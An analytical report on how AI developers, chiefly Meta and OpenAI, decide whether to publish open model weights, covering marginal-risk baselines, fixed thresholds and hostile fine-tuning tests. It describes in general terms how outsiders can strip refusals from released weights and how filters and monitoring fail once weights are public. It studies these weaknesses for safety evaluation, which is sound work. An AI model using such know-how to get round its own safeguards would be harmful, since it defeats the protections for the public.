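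The 2025 safety report compares this to a frog in slowly heating water, and says that developers or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before they start measuring margins. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same order in the standard risk management process, where an organisation fixes its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, well before it evaluates anything. If a marginal test uses a moving baseline, the criterion depends instead on the most recent release.

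One remedy is to freeze the baseline. In their 2025 workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga distinguish a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already released. They found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline applied. On the invented scale, a baseline frozen at 55 would block the second release, which stands 8 points above it. But a frozen baseline plus a fixed allowance amounts to a fixed danger level, here 60. It would forbid a model scoring 63 even when several similar models are already available, which gives up what made the marginal rule attractive.

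Another remedy is to combine the marginal test with a fixed ceiling on total risk. The releases at 59, 63 and 67 would pass, but the one at 71 would fail. This seems the better choice because it still judges releases by the risk they add when total risk is low, while limiting how far successive releases can raise it. Releases could still bring the total within a few points of the ceiling, so this approach also needs a safety margin.

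*marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter *The Real AI*, makes a stronger criticism and rejects every version of the test. It argues that a developer can pass any marginal test by moving at the same pace in smaller steps, and that ten companies each raising the risk by 1 per cent a month together raise it by about 10 per cent. The first argument is right. In the example, increases of 1 point would also cross the danger level, after sixteen releases instead of four. The second is less reliable for open weights. If ten companies publish models scoring 59 in the same month, an attacker has ten models that score 59, which is worse than having one but doesn't raise the risk by anything like ten times as much.

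A developer may add little to the risk of disaster even when the total risk is very high, as a comment under the post illustrates. The commenter imagines developers who are each 80 per cent likely to build an AI capable of killing everyone, with only a 10 per cent chance that it will have been made safe by then. With two such developers, the chance of disaster is 86.4 per cent. A third raises it to 89.3 per cent, and could truthfully say that it had added less than 3 percentage points.

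### Whether withholding a model changes anything

If the model at 71 is already public and another developer has an equally capable one, a fixed ceiling forbids releasing the second model even though an attacker can download the first. Defenders of open release say that withholding the second model deprives the public of its benefits and protects nobody. Gomes makes the same argument about countries, saying that capable open models are already in circulation and no single government can contain them.

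The reply works only if an equally capable model is available. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by AISI that leading open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber ability. A developer who published the weights of a model as capable as the best closed ones would therefore be releasing something with no open equal. A hosted model of the same ability is not a full substitute for an attacker because it has service-level safeguards, though Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that these always work. A developer whose model trails the leading open ones on the dangerous ability in question has a much better case.

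Sometimes a comparable model clearly exists. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with other models on a test of the practical know-how and troubleshooting involved in biological work. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, and the open models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well, so the marginal risk on this test was close to zero. But the best models, open and closed, also scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance, which a purely marginal test leaves out. OpenAI's researchers still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

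Even if another available model scores equally, Williams and colleagues argue that withholding a model makes no difference to deliberate misuse only if attackers know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because models with different strengths can be more harmful together than either is alone. A roughly equal open model is usually easy to hear about, but it may be too large for most people to run, as Kimi K3 is. Releasing a model that scored slightly lower but ran on one graphics card would make the ability available to people who could never have used Kimi K3, yet a comparison of scores would show no increase in risk.

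Accidents are different. If a model that gives bad medical advice is already available, a second model with the same fault still harms additional people.

Some of Williams and colleagues' objections are weaker when the competitor's model is open than when both companies' models are closed, which is the case they mainly had in mind. They doubt that a company can accurately measure a competitor's abilities or know what safeguards it has, but a developer can download an open model's weights and run the same tests and hostile fine-tuning on both models.

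Gomes goes further and argues that restriction can make matters worse, because people who can't get a model through monitored channels and have no good alternative will turn to informal channels or to providers in places with less oversight. The evidence is indirect. It includes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people get round restrictions, but not that withholding a dangerous model leads anyone to a worse one. Gomes accepts that monitored access combined with subsidies would keep more activity visible to auditors.

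Another problem with measuring against equivalent models is who releases them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that developers share no standard, so one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open. This supports the factual case of those who defend the comparison, since one careful company's restraint achieves little by itself. It also means that the least careful company sets the baseline for everybody else. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator can say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

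The reply can therefore justify releasing a model that matches existing ones, but never the first model at a given level. EleutherAI accepted this when it said it would withhold a model without precedent. Even a short delay can be useful if defenders have work to do in the meantime. EleutherAI considered a six-month lead negligible, but six months is a long time for a company that needs to patch its software. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) considers both whether a model is safe and whether the world around it is ready, and proposes releasing models in stages while defences improve.

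### Resetting the threshold for open weights

In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should count as having crossed a threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. They reason that developers wrote most thresholds for hosted models, whose safety depends partly on controls that an open release removes.

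They take their red lines, the outcomes no release may risk, from an earlier framework for AI in general, and then reset the margin of safety by considering four things together:

- **Deployment environment**: where and under what supervision people will run the model. With open weights this could be anywhere, with no supervision at all.
- **Threat source**: who might cause harm. With open weights this includes everyone from casual users to well-funded teams.
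- **Enabling capability**: what the model makes possible, measured at its worst after hostile fine-tuning.
- **Societal resilience**: how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through good network security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three items raise the risk, and the fourth determines how much of it a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds that resilience. Tse and colleagues want developers to make one overall judgement rather than test each item separately.

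The case for a lower threshold is sound, but a developer who lowers the threshold and also tests a fine-tuned model could count the same danger twice. On the invented scale, hostile fine-tuning raises the model's score from 10 to 58. A developer who scores the model as shipped would need a threshold 48 points lower to allow for this, and the right adjustment would differ for every model. The tuned model's score already includes the effect of fine-tuning, so any further reduction in the threshold needs a separate reason. Two good reasons are that more people can reach an open model and that later attackers may do better than the testers. Tse and colleagues say that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open weights, which is a reason to keep a margin even after a thorough test, but they don't say how wide it should be.

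Resilience is hard to apply as a measure because it varies between societies, while released weights are available everywhere at once. Tse and colleagues say that the same model may be above the threshold in one society and below it in another, depending on how well prepared each is. A developer in a country with excellent defences would still be giving the model to people who could use it against a country with poor ones, so the least prepared society within an attacker's reach seems a more cautious measure than the developer's own.

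The result places each model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights because the remaining risk is acceptable, both for the model itself and for versions that others might strip of safeguards or maliciously retrain. In the yellow zone, the developer opens access in stages or only to approved users. Zhipu did this with GLM-5.3, letting vetted security partners test it before widening access and finally releasing the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. DeepSeek has also set conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

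The framework's green zone covers modified versions, so they count in the release decision. Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a released model to cause harm.

Tse and colleagues give marginal risk a smaller role than the marginal-risk rule does, using it mainly to decide how closely to examine a model. A model that exceeds the closed frontier needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that matches it needs standardised tests, and one well below it needs only lighter checks. They also ask developers to review periodically whether small increases in risk across many releases have added up.

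However, measuring releases only against closed models leaves a gap. The strongest open model can qualify for lighter checks because it is well below the closed frontier, even though it is the most dangerous model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. Also comparing each release with the best open model would close this gap.

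## Meta's rules and the release of Muse Spark Open

Meta became known in AI for publishing its models' weights. It released the first Llama model in February 2023, and according to Fortune (2026), the Llama family gave Meta influence over the field while competitors earned more from selling access. Meta's first safety framework had no rule for what other people might do to those weights. The version that replaced it in April 2026 requires Meta to test how dangerous a model could become by fine-tuning it before publishing its weights. Muse Spark Open, released that October, was Meta's first large open model after the change.

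### Six outcomes and three levels

Meta (2025) published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025, in line with the promise it had made at Seoul. It started from disasters rather than abilities. Meta listed outcomes it wanted to prevent, wrote threat scenarios describing how somebody might bring each one about, and then asked what a model would have to be able to do to make the scenario work. There were six outcomes:

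- **Cyber 1**: an automated attack that breaks into a well-defended company network from start to finish.
- **Cyber 2**: automated discovery and exploitation of serious unknown flaws in popular software, before defenders can patch them.
- **Cyber 3**: widespread economic damage from automated scams.
- **Chemical and biological 1**: people with low or moderate skill making known weapons of medium impact.
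- **Chemical and biological 2**: highly skilled people making high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known agents.
- **Chemical and biological 3**: highly skilled people developing high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

The list included only outcomes that were plausible, catastrophic, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Each outcome also had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools. Meta then sorted each model into one of three levels.

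| Level | What the model does | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Release |
| High | Gives significant uplift, but does not enable anyone to carry out a whole scenario | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Would "uniquely enable" a scenario, in a way Meta cannot mitigate in the planned deployment | Stop development |

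Meta did not quantify "significant uplift", because it thought the science of evaluation couldn't yet support a number. Experts would discuss the evidence, and senior managers would make the final decision.

### What "uniquely" meant

The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, welcomed Meta's admission that some models might be too dangerous to release, but found the thresholds narrow and ambiguous. In its view, they left unclear whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack if another model would do just as well, or if a small group of human experts could manage it.

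Meta had partly answered this in its glossary. A model was Critical only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Under that definition, a model as dangerous as one already on the market could never be Critical. The High level had a similar but less obvious loophole, because Meta defined an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". The baseline for both levels therefore moves as new models are released, which lets risk build up in small steps.

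The Center for AI Policy also objected that Meta's rules would not cover a model that helped with only one important step, because a model had to have all the abilities a scenario requires. This objection is fair for the Critical level, where Meta looked for the full set of abilities before testing whether a model could enable the scenario. It is less fair for the High level, which covered any model that greatly improved someone's performance on a key task.

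The Critical level applied only if Meta could not mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", so the company could also avoid stopping development by planning a narrower deployment, or by adding safeguards so heavy that they made the model much less useful. These options would help little with an open release, because publishing the weights is the broadest form of deployment and few mitigations are available for it.

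Two of the group's complaints are now out of date. It pointed out that the framework covered only misuse by people and that no American law required Meta to follow it. Meta has since added loss of control as a risk, and California now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

### Where the 2025 text was silent

Meta mentioned open release several times in the 2025 framework, mostly as a benefit. It intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". It promised to consider the planned form of release when choosing tests, and to equip the tested model with the "tools and scaffolding" that an attacker might use to improve it. The second promise is the closest the framework came to addressing modified versions. The main text does not discuss fine-tuning by outsiders, merging or the removal of safeguards. "Tools" could be stretched to include fine-tuning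 software, but nothing obliged Meta to read it that way.

Stranger still, the framework prescribed tests of how well mitigations withstand attack for models "not being considered for external release", which are the models that the fewest people can attack.

Meta gave four examples of mitigations, and they fare badly once the weights are public:

- **Fine-tuning**, here meaning Meta's own safety training, is the only one that travels inside the file, and further fine-tuning can undo it.
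- **Misuse filtering and response protocols** work only on a service that somebody chooses to filter.
- **Sanctions screening and blocking by country** can refuse an official download but can't reach a copy on another site.
- **Staged release** keeps some of its value, since any defences that people built during the early stages are still there after the last one.

In the evaluation section of its framework, Meta said it would not release a High model externally. In the table of levels, it also told staff to reduce such a model's risk to moderate. The framework did not rule out doing this by training the model to refuse harmful requests, then rating it Moderate and publishing the weights. Someone outside Meta could then remove the refusals and have a High model again within days.

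Meta also argued that openness helps it judge risk, because outside experts and "the broader community" can assess a public model. This is partly right, since Dombrowski and colleagues needed Llama's weights to make the direct edits that exposed what its refusals were hiding. But their results came after the release, when Meta could use them only for its next model. A company can get much of the same information before release, while it can still act on it, by letting a few outside teams test the model, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3.

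### The April 2026 rewrite

Meta replaced its first framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026. In its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta said the same standards apply to open models, models behind an API and closed models.

The new version lowers the threshold for rating a model High but loosens the restrictions that follow. A model is now High if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning that it would be a material factor in it, whereas the old wording required significant uplift. The action at High changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and at Critical from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta can release a High model once it has shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

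This trade-off is reasonable for a hosted model. Whether it is reasonable for open weights depends on which safeguards Meta counts, and the new framework adds a rule about this that the old one lacked. When Meta judges whether safeguards are strong enough for an open-weight release, it must consider adversaries "capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". If Meta is considering releasing the weights, it "will engage in domain-specific capability training" to estimate the most the model could do. This is effectively an adversarial fine-tuning test, although the framework doesn't call it that. The same rule applies to a hosted model that customers can fine-tune.

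The cyber tests illustrate the rule. Meta first sets the model simple hacking puzzles, each with one target and few defences, and allows ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower and runs no further tests. If it reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta treats it as High and holds the deployment until it has run harder tests. These include breaking into a simulated corporate network without setting off an alert and exploiting a critical flaw in popular software. For an open release, Meta must also measure the model after fine-tuning. If a model solved 70 per cent of the puzzles in each category before fine-tuning and 80 per cent after, it would pass the first stage as a plain hosted product, but Meta would have to run the harder tests before publishing its weights.

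The chemical and biological rules are looser. Meta's example of an acceptable result for a High model is at least 80 per cent refusals or safe answers on BioTIER, a set of dangerous biology requests, and at least 40 per cent under typical adversarial attacks. Meta may raise these figures for riskier deployments. They measure resistance to clever prompts, not to retraining, and the second figure allows up to 60 per cent of the attacks to succeed. Filters and account monitoring might catch many of those attacks on a hosted service, but they don't come with the weights.

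A strict reading of the general rule about continued training should close this gap. Meta could then release a High model's weights only if the model's safeguards survived fine-tuning, and refusals mostly don't. That would limit Meta to opening models that stay below High even after hostile training, or models whose dangerous abilities it has removed in a way that others can't easily reverse.

Meta also changed the baseline but did not include this in the list of key changes at the end of the document. An outcome is now "net new" if nobody could cause it using existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". Several cyber scenarios likewise compare an attack with what would be feasible without frontier AI. This is close to the fixed, pre-AI baseline that Chen and Alaga described, and it prevents Meta from excluding an attack because somebody else's model already makes it possible. But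 the glossary still defines uplift studies as comparisons with people who have "existing AI models". These baselines conflict, and whether Meta releases a model could depend on which one its staff apply.

Under Meta's framework, minor modifications to a model, including fine-tuning and added tools, inherit the original model's risk level and must have at least equivalent safeguards. This clause most naturally covers Meta's own changes rather than other people's, because Meta defines frontier AI as a model that "we are developing for deployment". Meta couldn't make others keep its safeguards in any case. Meta promises to update its public report on a model when it moves that model from closed to open, or after a major incident. The framework doesn't mention merging or distillation by others, although Meta says it may explore how a model could be dangerous in combination with other models.

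Under the April framework, Meta considers what modified versions of a model could do when deciding whether to release it. The framework calls for this estimate only once, before publication, and does not require Meta to keep tracking the derivatives that people actually make.

### Zuckerberg's case for openness

By this time Meta had become more hesitant about open weights. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Over the following year, Meta released some models with open weights and others without.

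In August 2026, Zuckerberg argued in *The Future is for Everyone* that the main danger is concentration of power. If AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions may hold it, he argued, those institutions gain enormous power, and he thinks history gives little reason to trust that such power will stay benevolent. He called a balance of power "the foundation of safety". In a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, he added that restricting today's open-source ecosystem would be a mistake and that Meta will resume releasing "some" open models.

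Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked why Meta thinks that it or anyone else could control something exponentially smarter than people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he wants governments to pause advanced AI development. He objects to building superintelligence at all, and his objection barely addresses Zuckerberg's claim about who should hold the weights.

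A more direct problem is that balance works differently for different harms. If attackers and defenders both have a model that finds software flaws, the defenders can patch what they find, and wide access may well leave everyone safer. With a biological weapon, a thousand well-meaning people with the same model don't offset the harm from one who uses it to start an outbreak. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore a good reason to prefer openness in general, but it can't settle whether to publish a particular model. He seems to accept this, given the word "some". Patience (2026) says in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that the essay also sets out a new independent board structure for decisions about model releases.

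### Muse Glimmer

On the day of the essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that runs on a good home computer. Verdict reports that Meta had trained it partly on the outputs of the closed Muse Spark, and that Meta said it had assessed the model for open-weight release in all relevant categories.

Meta's model card, reposted in Unsloth's *Muse-Glimmer-30B*, describes that assessment. Glimmer is generally weaker than Muse Spark, so it does not count as frontier AI under the framework, which did not require Meta to test it. Meta did so anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated all three kinds of risk moderate or lower. It did not assess hacking and loss of control separately, but inferred their rating from the first Muse Spark, a stronger model that had received the same rating.

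Meta did run tests for chemistry and biology. Glimmer scored about the same as other open models of its size, and below the much larger open Kimi K3 on all six benchmarks listed in the card. Meta concluded that the model was unlikely to "materially enable new threats". This marginal-risk argument is fairly convincing for a model this size, since anyone who wanted dangerous knowledge could download a more capable one. Meta supported it with separate tests on the obstacles that usually stop real attackers, which also indicated moderate or lower risk.

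The card does not report any hostile fine-tuning. It recommends that people who deploy Glimmer add their own guardrails, which is sensible advice for a business, but an attacker would have no reason to follow it.

### Muse Spark Open

Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model in early August and promised five days later to publish its weights. It released them as Muse Spark Open on 15 October, after more safety training. The open version has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Meta advertised that the whole model fits on two Apple desktop computers, so a small office could run it.

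The safety section of Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), is short. Meta writes that open weights "carry their own considerations" and that it added extra safety training in response. It reports strong safeguards in every risk category it measured. It evaluated the model under what it now calls the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework and says the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

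PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta engineers, confirms that the extra training was meant to resist misuse of the bare weights. Misuse is harder to resist when someone retrains the weights, and the announcement doesn't mention hostile fine-tuning.

Meta helped people fine-tune the model from the first day, so it probably did not overlook the possibility. The same engineers added support for Muse Spark Open to TorchTitan, a free training tool, for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), and wrote that they were excited to see how far the community could take it. They also mention that the model shares its base with Muse Spark 1.3, a later, closed model. The weights therefore contain whatever knowledge both models started from, and with further training a well-equipped team might recover some of the improvement that Meta got from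 the same base.

The missing test matters because of the results for an earlier model in the family, Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had released in July as a hosted model. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that the model without its safeguards reached High for chemical and biological risk, and that Meta could not rule out High for hacking. The hacking result was borderline. The model solved 93 per cent of one set of hacking puzzles, up from 65 per cent for its predecessor, but scored below 1 per cent on two harder benchmarks where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 15 and 26 per cent.

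Meta reduced both risks to moderate or lower with several layers of safeguards. The model itself refused dangerous requests. On BioTIER, it refused or answered safely 97.7 per cent of the time, far above the 80 per cent that the framework gives as an example. Meta also deterred persistent abusers, studied patterns in users' activity over time, and designed some protections specifically for the API. Of these safeguards, only the refusals built into the model could carry over to an open release.

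Several things could explain how a later model from the same family met the threshold with only its built-in safeguards. Meta may have found that the new safety training survives a serious attempt to remove it, which would be a notable technical result. Meta may have weakened the model's knowledge of dangerous biology. It may also have changed the threshold when it renamed the framework, or compared the model with open ones that people could already download, as it had done with Glimmer.

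That last explanation has some numbers behind it. Meta ran the same six chemistry and biology benchmarks on Muse Spark 1.1 and, for the Glimmer card, on Kimi K3. Put side by side, the percentages are close:

| Benchmark | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark 1.1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3 | 61.9 | 59.6 |
| Virology (VCT) | 37.0 | 52.0 | 48.0 |
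| Hazardous biology (WMDP-Bio) | 86.5 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| Hazardous chemistry (WMDP-Chem) | 75.2 | 87.0 | 84.2 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 88.0 | 81.9 |

Muse Spark 1.1 is ahead on four of the six and averages less than two points more. This comparison is only a rough guide, because Muse Spark 1.1 isn't the model Meta opened and Meta may have used different settings in the two sets of tests. It suggests that a marginal test would have allowed the release, or come close. Under a fixed threshold, however, it would matter that Meta had rated the model with these scores High. Meta's announcement said the open model met "the thresholds" without saying what Meta had compared it with, so the announcement doesn't show which kind of test Meta applied.

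If the renamed framework keeps the April rule, Meta should have a measurement of Muse Spark Open after hostile fine-tuning. Meta did part of this kind of testing for the July report, using a version of Muse Spark 1.1 that had never learned to refuse. That test shows what an attacker could get by removing the refusals. The April rule also requires training the model in the dangerous subject, to see what an attacker could add. Until Meta publishes results from that training, outsiders have only its statement that the model passed and good evidence about how the unmodified version behaves.

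### Keeping Muse Wonder closed

When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it had recently launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, whose weights it kept private. In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. Kitson contrasts this with a recent podcast in which Zuckerberg suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

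"Security" could mean that Muse Wonder crossed a threshold, or only that Meta wants to see how people misuse the model before giving up control of it. "Performance" is hard to read as a safety reason. Kitson reports no test result to support either reason. Wang's "generally" sounds more like a standing policy of holding back the newest models than a finding about this one. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta was similarly noncommittal in September, when it would not say whether it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.3.

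Holding back the newest model has some safety value. Muse Spark 1.2 was a hosted product for about ten weeks before Meta released the weights, which gave Meta time to see how people tried to misuse the model while it could still change the filters. But the policy keeps the open model behind Meta's best model, however capable that model is. As Muse Wonder's successors improve, so will the models Meta is willing to release. Only a fixed threshold, applied to the fine-tuned version, would give Meta a point at which to stop.

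## OpenAI's rules and the decision to release gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, according to Fortune (2025). The larger model has 117 billion parameters and runs on one high-end graphics processor. The smaller has 21 billion and needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Under OpenAI's rules, its evaluators already had to consider what outsiders could do by fine-tuning released weights, eight months before Meta adopted a similar rule.

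### What counted as High

The rules were in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. It has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI tracks a category only if it could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each category has a High threshold, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, for models that create a new kind of danger.

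Two of the High thresholds mattered most for gpt-oss:

- **Biology and chemistry**: the model gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background.
- **Cybersecurity**: the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws.

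Other companies' releases don't affect OpenAI's biology threshold, because its baseline is fixed at 2021. Even if other developers had already published models that helped novices make a known pathogen, a similar model from OpenAI would still be rated High. It might not have been rated High under Meta's 2025 framework, which measured uplift against existing AI models. OpenAI's cyber threshold is less clear because it refers to "existing bottlenecks" without giving a date. This could mean the bottlenecks of 2021 or those that remain for attackers who already have the best open models.

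### Open weights in the framework

OpenAI briefly mentions releasing weights three times in the framework. It gives releasing an existing model's weights as an example of a change that can require new reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. An appendix lists releasing weights among the access conditions that OpenAI could vary between users, alongside rate limits and fine-tuning access.

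The most important mention of released weights is in OpenAI's rules for testing. Under these rules, evaluators should approximate the full capability an attacker could extract from the model. They should use a version that almost never refuses, give it the best available agent software, and adapt the test to the access attackers will have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

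That wording largely settles what the Seoul commitments left open. If a model's capability is whatever an attacker could extract from it, including by fine-tuning, then a released model counts as High when a fine-tuned version of it reaches High. OpenAI therefore can't treat a dangerous derivative as somebody else's separate product.

However, the wording, with its "should" and "e.g.", leaves OpenAI free to decide how much data and computing power to give its imagined attacker, and the framework has no rule about merging. OpenAI also treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because methods keep improving. It promises to reassess its evaluations as methods improve, but if a reassessment found gpt-oss more dangerous than earlier tests had, OpenAI could do little more than publish a warning.

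### Who judges the results

Test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and, if so, whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It can also ask for deeper tests or outside opinions.

The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk or decide without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms. The group's conclusion about gpt-oss was therefore an expert judgement from inside the company rather than an independent approval.

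### Three questions before release

In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company describes three questions that it investigated before publishing the weights.

| Question | Version of gpt-oss-120b tested | Compared with | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model reach High by default? | As released | OpenAI's indicators for High in all three categories | No |
| Could an attacker fine-tune it to High? | Adversarially fine-tuned | High in biology and chemistry, and in cybersecurity | No |
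| Would it significantly advance biological capability among open models? | As released and adversarially fine-tuned | Other open models as released | No |

OpenAI examined self-improvement only in the default model. This is a smaller omission than it seems, because the High threshold for self-improvement depends on how much a model helps OpenAI's own researchers, which is hard to apply to a version made by someone outside the company.

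When it considers fine-tuning, OpenAI counts modified versions of its model against its own threshold. It argues that a rigorous assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Its staff therefore trained versions of gpt-oss-120b for biology and for hacking, and kept them private. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model stayed below the High threshold in both areas, "even with robust fine-tuning that leveraged OpenAI's field-leading training stack". Few attackers in 2025 could have matched that training stack, so the result was more reassuring than the same result from a weaker team.

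The question about other open models is about marginal risk. OpenAI ran its biology tests on several of these models and found that, on most tests, at least one came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b without any hostile fine-tuning. Leaving the other models untuned makes the marginal test stricter. But OpenAI gave no figure for how large an advance would have been too large. It also asked the question only about biology, so the card has no matching conclusion about hacking.

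Both answers favoured release, so OpenAI did not have to decide which mattered more. If the fine-tuned model had stayed below High but had been far better at biology than any other open model, the comparison would have been a reason for caution. OpenAI could still have released gpt-oss, because its framework has no rule against release in that case.

### Why OpenAI released it

gpt-oss stayed below High after hostile fine-tuning, which removed the framework's main obstacle to release. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of the fine-tuned models, also reports that they performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below High in biology.

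The capability tests that OpenAI describes used the larger model. Extending OpenAI's conclusion to gpt-oss-20b therefore requires assuming that a smaller model trained in much the same way is less dangerous. That is a fair assumption when judging whether a model reaches a fixed threshold of ability, but it is less useful for judging how widely people could misuse the smaller model, which runs on far more computers.

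OpenAI's reasons for wanting an open model had little to do with these tests. Fortune reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters he wanted to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible" and hoped the release would enable new kinds of research. In a policy statement, OpenAI argued that open models help governments and institutions whose data cannot leave the country. It also quoted its earlier advice to the White House that open and closed models together could encourage people to build AI "on American rails". As written, the framework does not let these benefits offset a High result, because the decision depends on whether safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

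### What downstream developers have to do

OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models after release, and that it could not then add safeguards or revoke access. It also says that, in some contexts, developers and businesses will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections around its hosted products. It calls the document a model card rather than a system card because other people will build the systems that use the models and make their own decisions about safety.

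A clinic that puts gpt-oss on its website would have to supply its own filters and watch for abuse. OpenAI doesn't make the clinic responsible for finding out whether someone could fine-tune the model to give advice on weapons. This division of work seems sensible. The clinic knows its patients and can filter what the model tells them, but it lacks the expertise and computing power to run a hostile fine-tuning test. The result also couldn't affect the release, because the weights would already be public by the time the clinic downloaded them.

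### If the fine-tuned model had reached High

OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For misuse, OpenAI describes three kinds of argument that could show this, and all of them run into trouble with open weights:

- **Usage monitoring**: OpenAI catches people who misuse the model before they do too much harm. It can't monitor copies on other people's machines.
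- **Trust-based access**: OpenAI gives the model only to people it trusts. It could send the weights to a few vetted organisations, but a public download has no such limit.
- **Robustness**: attackers can't get the dangerous help out of the model. Refusal training is one way to achieve this, and removing dangerous knowledge is another.

The robustness argument looks the most promising, because removing refusals doesn't restore knowledge that was never in the weights. But OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data before running the hostile fine-tuning, so a High result in biology would have shown that this filtering and the refusal training together were not enough. OpenAI could then have kept the model behind an API, where the other two arguments might work, or removed more of the dangerous knowledge and run the test again.

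The security rules also seem to rule out publishing the weights of a High model, because they require strong security controls, including strict limits on who can access the model. For self-improvement, security controls are the only safeguard the framework lists at High, so publishing the weights would remove the one protection it requires.

However, OpenAI never states outright that it will not publish a High model's weights. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, found it unclear how much assurance High safeguards must provide. The reviewer regarded misuse as lower-stakes when a company can withdraw a model from its API, but a company cannot withdraw weights that are already public.

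There is also an exception for marginal risk. If another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it:

1. judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk;
2. publicly acknowledges the change; and
3. keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

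If gpt-oss had reached High in biology, OpenAI's comparison with other open models could have mattered a great deal. Some rivals close to it might have been High as well, and OpenAI might then have been able to use the exception. But the third condition would have been hard to meet. If an attacker can strip the refusals from both gpt-oss and a rival model, OpenAI can't claim to be more protective just because its model refuses more often as released. It would need a safeguard in the weights that is harder to remove.

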